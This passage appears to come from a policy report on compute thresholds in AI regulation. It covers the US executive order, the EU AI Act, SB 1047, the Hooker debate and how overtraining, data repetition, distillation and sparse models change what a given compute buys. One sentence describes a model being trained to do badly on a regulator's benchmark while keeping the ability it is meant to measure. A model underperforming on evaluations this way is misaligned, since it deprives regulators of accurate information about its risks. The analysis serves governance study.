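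*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a second policy paper, appeared in February 2024, after the US order. It shared six authors with the first paper, so it is not an independent opinion. It reproduced Kaplan's loss curves and cited Hoffmann's correction. According to the paper, the correction changed the shape of the curves but not the conclusion that scale brings strong returns.

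In places, the paper claims more than those studies measured. It says scaling laws predict that sophisticated capabilities grow with compute, but the laws it cites describe loss. It later corrects this by warning that scores on individual tasks can change suddenly. It also says that better architectures and training methods have steeper scaling laws, whereas Hestness and colleagues had found that better methods lowered the curve without making it steeper.

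The paper mainly argues that compute is practical to regulate because of the hardware it requires. Chips are physical objects that a government can count and a supplier can withhold, while anyone can copy data, code or a trained model at almost no cost. A large training run needs thousands of chips, in data centres that can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and a single manufacturer makes most of the advanced chips. These facts about hardware do not depend on scaling laws.

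### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", broadly the same class of models as frontier AI. Companies had to tell the government about:

- training they were carrying out or planning, and how they protected it from attack
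- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm

Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include any test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run such tests, but Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the reporting duty put strong pressure on them to do so, since a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

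These duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the duties by switching number formats. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

A separate rule required anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The rule applied to machines in a single data centre, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or about the combined peak speed of 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum. A cluster a tenth of the size could do the same work in about four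 months, so the rule did not cover every cluster on which a company could train a model above the 10^26-operation threshold.

The order also called for regulations that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers training models that could be used in cyberattacks. The interim definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the reportable size.

All these figures were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce had to replace them with new technical conditions and update those regularly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. By then the 10^26 figure had spread to other proposals, including California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

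### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. Its most demanding duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

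The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the total compute used to train it is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

Under Article 52, the provider can contest the classification by trying to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. Heim and Koessler consider this especially sensible when compute is the only reason for the classification, because compute is a rough guide to risk.

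The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of the class if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, acting on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the model's capabilities and its number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market, which is also one of the criteria.

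Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Heim and Koessler object to the second reason because cheaper computing lets more developers reach 10^25 FLOP but doesn't make a model trained with that amount more capable.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

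Section 4.2 of the US order sets the thresholds without giving reasons for them. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published a few months earlier, justifies 10^26 on the grounds that available estimates suggested no model had yet been trained with that much compute. The shared figure suggests influence but doesn't prove it, since 10^26 is a round number. Sastry and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, describe the order's threshold as designed to capture future models.

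In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Heim and Koessler found none officially reported by July. However, one biological model already appeared to exceed the 10^23 threshold.

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP fits the wording of the Act, which refers to the most advanced models and the state of the art. As of July 2024, one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially reported training compute above the threshold. Estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it too, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more. The threshold therefore roughly separated the leading models of the day from the rest.

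This explains the order of magnitude but not the exact number, since scaling laws give no reason to prefer 10^25 to 3 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler treat the choice as a decision about which mistakes to risk. In mid-2024, they placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold above that range covers only the few models most likely to have unfamiliar abilities, but could miss dangerous ones. A threshold below it leaves a margin of safety, but burdens developers whose models turn out to be harmless. The United States first set its threshold above the frontier, while the EU first set its threshold at the frontier.

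Neither threshold will keep its position relative to the largest training runs unless someone updates it. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, training compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, and the American threshold is ten times the European one.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for a limited purpose. They accept that compute is only a loose guide to risk, so they argue that it should trigger duties that are fairly light and easy to reverse, such as notifying a regulator and evaluating the model. They would then base lasting safeguards on the evaluation results. For example, a developer might have to protect a model's weights as a precaution, but could relax that protection if tests found nothing dangerous.

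Other fields of law also use numerical thresholds to trigger an inquiry, without treating a crossed threshold as proof of harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency starts some ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates further if it does.

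Heim and Koessler thought both laws mostly followed this approach. The European duty to reduce systemic risks seemed to go further, since it applies to every model in the class. They suggested that the codes of practice, which spell out how providers can comply, should tie specific safeguards to evaluation results.

Their reasons for choosing compute as the filter are in the table, along with whether each depends on scaling laws.

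| Reason | Basis | Depends on scaling laws? |
|---|---|---|
| It tracks capability and risk | More compute lowers loss, which tends to improve capability | Yes |
| It is hard to evade | Using less compute generally makes the model less capable | Yes |
| It is easy to count | Operations follow from the model's design or from hardware use | No |
| It is known early | Developers plan large training runs in advance | No |
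| Outsiders can check it | Cloud companies can see how much computing a customer uses | No |
| It follows cost | Each operation costs money | No |

The first reason links the law to the research on loss. Heim and Koessler wrote that using compute as a proxy for risk "hinges on the validity of scaling laws", and they expected any weakening of that relationship to be gradual.

One argument for compute thresholds is that developers have less reason to evade them than thresholds based on test scores. A developer could train a model to do badly on a regulator's benchmark while keeping the ability it is meant to measure. Cutting training compute, with the same architecture and training method, should produce a weaker model. However, a developer whose plan balances parameters and data as poorly as Gopher's did could correct the balance and drop below a threshold without raising the loss.

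Training compute can be estimated with simple arithmetic. Heim and Koessler calculate that an A100 running at its peak speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so ten thousand of them would take a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations. A cloud company can do a similar calculation from its own records without seeing the customer's data or model design, which makes outside checks possible. Evaluations can give better information about risk, but the model has to exist first, and checking the results may require access to confidential details.

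Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 about $70 million, if chips rent for $1.80 an hour, which they call an optimistic price. These sums exclude salaries and earlier experiments. A threshold at either level therefore spares most small companies and university groups, but it will spare fewer as computing gets cheaper. If the compute available per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, as it had for machine-learning chips, a 10^26 run will cost $7 million after about seven years.

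Compute is convenient to regulate because it is countable, predictable, open to outside checks and closely tied to cost. These reasons do not depend on scaling laws, but they could not justify a threshold by themselves, because the electricity used in training has the same properties. Compute is a better choice because it is more closely connected with what the model can do.

That connection also influenced which compute Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count. The scaling laws they relied on describe pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, so they recommended leaving out later fine-tuning, which usually added only about 1% to the total. The recitals of the AI Act, which explain its provisions, include fine-tuning in the count. Yet changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler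 therefore suggested choosing a threshold with finished products in mind and perhaps lowering it by a factor of about ten to allow for future improvements.

Their reasoning gives much less support to the American threshold for biological models. They argue that a threshold for a special field makes sense only if compute strongly predicts risk there, and research on scaling in biology was scarce. Data quality matters much more for specialised tools, such as those that predict protein structures, than for general-purpose models. These tools also need about a hundredth of the compute, so many more developers could reach a low threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

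## 2024: the dispute over whether scaling laws justify a threshold

A few weeks after the EU adopted the AI Act, Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support any fixed threshold. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing for policymakers from the same month, draws on her essay.

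The law review article by Pistillo and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI defends thresholds against the same objections. Lennart Heim co-wrote it, so it is not independent of his paper with Koessler. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, also defends thresholds against them.

### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker argued that compute is becoming a less reliable guide to performance. Her main evidence came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In two years, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%, and a growing number of larger models scored below the best small ones. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker credited cleaner training data and better methods,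 such as training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. She also expected a new architecture to eventually change the relationship between compute and performance again. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, also disputed that improvement comes from greater scale.

These comparisons sort models by number of parameters, whereas the scaling laws use the number of training operations. *Scaling AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends comparing models by training compute instead, because a small model trained on enough data can beat a larger one, as Chinchilla did. Qwen3-8B, for example, took more compute to train than the far larger GPT-3. When a small model beats a larger one, the reason may therefore be that it was trained with more compute.

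Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency, which shows that Hooker's conclusion still holds for individual models even when researchers measure compute directly.

Transformer accepted that small models sometimes win, but argued that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If that continues, a new dangerous capability will probably appear first in one of the largest models, even if smaller ones acquire it later. Pistillo and colleagues see a benefit in this order, because careful frontier developers would have time to study the capability and prepare defences before it spreads. The argument covers only a capability's first appearance, and Transformer deliberately did not address what to do once smaller models catch up.

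### Predicting where danger begins

Hooker argued that a scientific case for a threshold requires a forecast of which risks appear at which scale. In her view, scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, and results on practical tasks are often inconsistent. Code generation is an exception, and improves fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. Many scaling laws were fitted to fewer than 100 models, which may be too few to establish a power law. She also pointed out that a developer planning its next model has to extrapolate much less far than a legislator writing a rule to last for years. She suggested that forecasts would improve if governments specified the risks and the range of compute that concerned them.

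Pistillo and colleagues agree that practical abilities don't improve smoothly with compute, but they still consider compute a reasonable basis for estimating what a model can do. They treat unexpected abilities as a reason to examine large models, since a developer may release one without knowing everything it can do.

Transformer proposed that a regulator set the threshold above GPT-4's compute and below the amount expected for GPT-5, require testing of every model above it, and raise the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous. The regulator wouldn't have to predict how much compute makes a model dangerous. The procedure is practical because leading models tend to arrive in waves with similar compute and abilities, as GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 did.

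The procedure depends heavily on the tests. Pistillo and colleagues point out that showing a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing it has one. Better prompts or added tools may later bring out an ability that the first tests missed. If the regulator had already raised the threshold, similar new models would no longer face testing.

### What an operation count leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of capability would not measure risk. Hooker gave the example of two models with equal training compute, only one of which has gone through safety training. Both would fall on the same side of a compute threshold. Cohere said risk also depends on where people use a model. A model that searches a historical archive can do less harm than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. Cohere compared a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, without checking whether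 the current feeds a lightbulb or a dangling live wire.

Transformer conceded that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery. It defended them for what it called anticipated risks, which come from abilities that models do not yet have but may soon develop, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon. Hooker questioned whether those risks should come first, a choice that scaling laws do not resolve. Almost no model in use in 2024 exceeded the thresholds, yet existing models already spread misinformation and reproduced bias. Governments also had few technical staff to deal with either kind of risk.

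Hooker also found gaps in how the laws define the count:

- A developer can combine several separately trained models and average their results. The rules don't make clear whether to add up the compute of all of them.
- One company may release a model partway through its development and another may continue training it, which makes the total hard to trace.
- The US order's lower threshold covered models trained primarily on biological sequence data, so a developer could escape it by keeping such data below half of the total. Galactica-120B can work with biological sequences although they were not its main training data.
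- Multilingual models need extra compute for each language, so a single threshold may penalise developers who serve more languages. Cohere itself builds such models.

Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has no standard for measuring training compute, and that a regulator would struggle to verify the share of biological data. They recommend careful drafting, additional criteria, and monitoring of compute use below the threshold to detect avoidance. Transformer considered secret training very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government with a good chance of being caught. That answers the worry about concealment, but most of Hooker's loopholes are legal, so a developer could use them openly, for example by limiting its biological data to 49%.

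Another objection was that training compute doesn't capture improvements that come from extra computation when people use a model. Transformer replied that a law could also count that computation, or cover any model as capable as those above the threshold.

### A line on a smooth curve

Hooker objected that no law had justified 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number. The scaling curve doesn't supply a justification. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published and the best split between parameters and tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives these losses:

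| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss (nats) | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2.005 | |
| 10^24 | 1.911 | 0.094 |
| 10^25 | 1.845 | 0.066 |
| 10^26 | 1.799 | 0.046 |
| 10^27 | 1.767 | 0.032 |

Between the European and American thresholds, the predicted loss falls from about 1.85 to 1.80 nats, equivalent to raising the probability of the true next token from 15.8% to 16.5%. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss still above the floor, so no increase stands out from the others. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a fall of only about 0.03 nats. Both calculations extend the formula far beyond the runs used to fit it, but the curve would still be smooth with a different floor or exponent.

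Scores on individual tasks can jump as compute increases, but the jumps don't all happen at the same amount of compute. LaMDA, for example, needed about four times as much compute as GPT-3 before its arithmetic improved. Any single threshold would be too low for some abilities and too high for others.

A legal threshold doesn't have to sit at a break in a curve. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so driving at 51 km/h instead of 50 adds about 4%, with no sudden jump at 50. Legislators set a speed limit by weighing safety against journey times, and choose a round number because drivers have to know it. Hooker herself listed speed limits and blood alcohol limits among successful fixed thresholds. Cohere wanted what a threshold measures to have a clear, direct or linear relationship to the harm, and a linear relationship has no break either.

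Hooker argued that those limits succeeded because they apply to quantities with stable, roughly bell-shaped distributions. The distribution of training compute is heavily skewed by a few enormous models, and it shifts from year to year. The skew seems less important than the shift, since the EU's Digital Services Act can set a threshold of 45 million users even though a few online platforms have far more users than the rest. Better methods will let developers get more capability from 10^25 FLOP, whereas a car travelling at 50 km/h will have the same energy next year as it does now. The number of models above a fixed threshold also changes. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

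Hooker proposed examining the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines several indicators of risk. The EU already defines the risk of poverty relative to median income, and the United States adjusts a consumer credit threshold for inflation each year. A fixed percentage would guarantee that some current models receive scrutiny and would make the regulator's workload more predictable.

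A percentage has its own problems. If the index includes test results, someone has to test every model before ranking them, and a developer cannot know before training where its model will place. The percentage also stays the same whether none or many of a year's models are dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues prefer a compute threshold that a regulator can change quickly, with periodic reviews. They cite a study which found that US agencies were more likely to review their rules when given a clear interval.

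### Measuring risk and choosing what to examine

Participants in the dispute often confuse two claims. The first is that training compute measures risk, so a regulator can decide how to treat a model from its compute alone. The second is that compute is an easy way to choose which models to examine. Pistillo and colleagues defend only the second, as does Transformer. Transformer describes a two-stage system, in which compute decides which models developers must test and only the test results can lead to restrictions.

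In an invented example, developers release 1,000 models in a year, and five are dangerous:

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 20 | 980 |
| Dangerous models | 4 | 1 |

The threshold is a poor measure of risk, since 16 of the 20 models above it are harmless and one model below it is dangerous. It works much better as a filter for choosing which models to test, because a fifth of the models above it are dangerous, compared with about one in a thousand below. Testing the 20 models above it finds four of the five dangerous ones, provided the tests work.

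The two uses also differ in what a mistake costs:

| | Compute decides how to treat a model | Compute decides which models to test |
|---|---|---|
| False positive: harmless model above the threshold | The public loses a useful model, or the developer pays for needless safeguards | The developer pays for an unnecessary test |
| False negative: dangerous model below the threshold | The model reaches users without safeguards | The same, unless another rule catches it |

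Using compute as a filter makes false positives much less burdensome but does nothing about false negatives. It addresses Cohere's complaint that large, harmless models would face disproportionate scrutiny, as long as the tests are affordable and the duties that come with them are light. To address Hooker's warning about small, dangerous models, defenders of the threshold also need evidence that few dangerous models fall below it, or a second way to find them.

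Pistillo and colleagues accept that specialised models are a serious gap in compute thresholds. Their example is MegaSyn, a drug-design tool. Researchers reversed its goal so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within six hours it had produced tens of thousands of candidates, including some known biochemical agents. Some specialised models need so little compute that no practical threshold could cover them. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can still designate those that fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

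Testing every model would remove the gap but would be expensive. In the example, finding the fifth dangerous model could take 980 more tests. At an invented price of $1 million each, they would cost $980 million, which may still be worthwhile if the missed model could cause mass deaths. Transformer argued that requiring tests of every model would ruin many startups, because only the largest companies could afford them.

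Tests are also awkward to use as a legal trigger. Pistillo and colleagues note that test questions may have appeared in a model's training data, that small changes in wording can alter the results, and that different evaluators may reach different conclusions. Heim and Koessler likewise see capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds.

### California's SB 1047

The dispute reached a governor in 2024 through SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February. According to Bustamante, the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. Wiener amended it in August in response to the industry, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed it by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9.

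The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as copied in the AGORA database, covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model came under the same rules if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute figures but not the dollar amounts, which would rise with inflation.

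The cost condition could matter more than the compute condition. At the price Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the bill would cover only models trained with more than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the compute available per dollar doubled in 2.1 years, as they expected, the effective threshold would double too. Meanwhile, better methods would reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability. The cost condition protected small companies, but it would also have stopped the agency from extending the law to cheap, capable models.

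Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that included tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, it also needed an annual independent audit.

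SB 1047's ban on release depended on a model's assessed risk, so the bill used compute and cost mostly as a filter. But every covered model would have needed a safety plan, a shutdown capability and audits, even if tests found it harmless, so a false positive would have burdened a developer with considerably more than one test.

Supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the bill affected only an extremely small group of developers, many of whom already tested their models and had safety plans. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that opponents included OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense industry lobbying campaign and a fierce debate over whether the bill would save lives or crush progress in AI.

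Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) gave several reasons:

- By covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.
- It ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them.
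- It lacked an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and regulation had to keep pace with the technology.
- It might restrict the innovation that benefits the public.

Newsom agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said a state law might be justified if Congress did not act. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of large corporations.

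Newsom's reasons closely resemble Hooker's, although his message doesn't cite her. He was right that a threshold can miss dangerous small models, but fixing this would mean extending the law to more developers, which conflicts with his concern for innovation. SB 1047 used compute and cost to decide which developers had to assess risks, whereas he presented regulating by compute and cost as an alternative to evaluating a system's actual risks. His objection about basic functions is fairer, since several duties applied regardless of how anyone used the model or what the tests found.

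### Hooker's 2025 essay on the decline of scaling

In 2025, after leaving Cohere, Hooker extended her argument from regulation to the industry's strategy in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She again described the relationship between training compute and performance as uncertain and rapidly changing, and relied on the same examples of small models outperforming large ones. The objection to her earlier comparisons, that they are based on parameter counts instead of compute, applies here too.

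Investment writers also responded. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach noted that the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to computing infrastructure, and concluded that Hooker was either early to a major insight or about to be publicly wrong. The spending shows what companies expect from scaling, but it is weak evidence that scaling will deliver it. In *Scaling Law Skepticism*, MBI Deep Dives pointed out that Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, also had many sceptics.

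An article in Transformer offers another explanation for the slower growth of pre-training, though it was not a direct reply to Hooker. Companies have to divide their chips between pre-training, later training and serving users, and did not have enough for all three. OpenAI was under pressure to release a better model by summer 2025. It could improve GPT-5's reasoning by then, but not also make pre-training ten times larger.

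The two explanations have different consequences for a compute threshold. If a shortage of chips was the cause, larger pre-training runs should return as companies build more data centres, and a threshold could again separate new leading models from older ones. If Hooker is right, leading models may keep improving with little growth in training compute, and a threshold would not distinguish them from weaker models trained with the same amount.

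## 2023 to 2026: why the same compute buys different models

Training compute measures how much arithmetic went into a model, but not how the developer divided that arithmetic between parameters and tokens, how good the text was, whether the model learned from a stronger one, or how efficient the training method was. These factors probably account for much of the 41-fold gap in compute efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between models. Methods also improve from year to year, so the capabilities of models at a fixed compute threshold gradually change.

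### Small models trained for longer

The Chinchilla rule gives the model size and amount of training text that reach a given loss with the least training compute. It does not count the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about 2 operations per parameter for every token the model processes or generates. A developer who expects heavy use can save compute overall by training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, which is called overtraining.

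Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated how far a developer should go. For a chosen loss, they looked for the number of parameters N and training tokens D that minimise this total, where T is the number of tokens the model will process in use:

6ND + 2NT

If nobody uses the model, the Chinchilla optimum is the best choice. As the number of tokens the model will process in use grows, the best model gets smaller and its training gets longer. In one example, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model that will process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text would give the same loss and save 17% of the total compute.

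Developers have gone much further. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Google's Gemma 7B, trained on 6 trillion. These work out to about 290 and 860 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes:

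6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 22% more than Chinchilla's 5.88 × 10^23. The smaller model costs about a ninth as much to run, so the extra training pays for itself after about 1.1 trillion tokens of use. How well it predicts text compared with Chinchilla depends on which constants go into the Chinchilla formula:

| Source of the constants | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters (nats) | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens (nats) | Difference |
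|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.94 | 1.95 | 0.01 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 2.02 | 0.05 |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 1.99 | 2.10 | 0.11 |

The models are nearly equal with the published constants, but the small model does worse than Gopher with the refit. The last row comes from runs on different text, so only the difference can be compared with the other rows.

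Sardana and colleagues have the most relevant data, because they trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, while most of Hoffmann's runs had fewer than about 100. Loss kept falling as they added text, though only their smallest models, with 150 million parameters, went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter. But it fell more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters. So the published constants probably make the 8-billion-parameter model look better than it would be.

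Overtraining also means that models with the same loss can take very different amounts of compute to train. Under the published constants, a model with 26 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would match the 8-billion-parameter model's loss with half the compute. Under the refit, a model could match that loss with less than a fifth of the compute.

The effect is larger at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 208 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, and the published constants give it a loss of about 1.90 nats. A larger, compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold would cover the small model and miss the larger one. But more people can afford to run a small model. That matters for misuse, and training compute doesn't reflect it.

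### Repeated text

The 6ND rule counts every token the model processes, including tokens it has already processed. Four complete passes (epochs) over 1 trillion tokens therefore count the same as one pass over 4 trillion.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out what repeated text is worth. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

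D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. R* is a fitted constant, about 15, that sets how fast repeated text loses value. For 1 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 93% |
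| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 66% |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 37% |

However long training continues, the effective number never exceeds 16 trillion. The compute total keeps rising in proportion to the tokens processed.

Repeating training text a few times does little harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. With 44 passes, the loss of some models started to rise partway through training. The formula can't reproduce this rise, because it treats repeated text as useless at worst.

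Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by comparing models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. Their main experiments used models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, so the extra compute made those models worse.

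The order of the text also mattered. Chai and Xiong compared runs with the same total compute, model size, unique text and number of repetitions. Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through all the text in each epoch. At roughly four bytes per token, that is more than 1 nat per token. This was the worst case, and the models were small.

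### The quality and kind of text

Better text lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reviewed published estimates and put the gain from data selection at no more than threefold, a figure they consider highly uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly when the original text was noisy, and that mixing in Python code helped as much as doubling the amount of text, even for tasks in ordinary language.

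The choice of text can also change the best ratio of tokens to parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found an optimum of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two large web collections, with little variation between methods of selecting the text. *InfoLaw* (2026) proposes a scaling law that accounts for both data quality and repetition. A regulator would need detailed knowledge of a developer's data to apply such a law.

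The same increase in compute can improve models much less on one kind of data than on another. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 models on recorded speech without any text. The models' loss followed a power law in compute, as it does for text models. But their scores on a grammar test rose with compute at an exponent of 0.021, compared with 0.066 for text models. By these fits, an improvement in grammar scores that takes ten times the compute with text takes about 1,400 times the compute with speech.

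### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher can supply worked solutions that are rare in ordinary text. It can also supply its probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token a writer chose. The student can then reach a given level of performance with less training. The student's compute total excludes the operations used to train the teacher unless someone adds them.

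According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used distillation to teach its V3 model habits such as checking its own work. The teacher was one of the company's R1 models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Post-training, which included this distillation, took 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million hours of processor time, or about 0.2%. The published costs have no entry for training the R1 teacher, and they exclude earlier research and experiments.

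DeepSeek made distillation a larger part of its next generation of models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained a single student model to imitate them all. The student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities closer to those of the specialists. A compute total for the student alone would omit the compute used for the reinforcement learning that produced the specialists' skills.

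### Sparse models and two sums

Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters on each token. Many of their layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, the model scores every expert and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so a sparse model can store much more with the same training compute. Gundlach and colleagues use a figure from the literature for the gain, which is about twofold.

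DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold of 10^25 and about a thirtieth of 10^26. The total can be checked against processor time. Pre-training took 2.664 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 counted operations per second. That is plausible for a chip with a peak of about 10^15 in 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

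DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed other open models, including Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. Training a dense model of that size on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 11 times V3's total training compute and well above the European threshold.

DeepSeek published the weights of two V4 models in 2026. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

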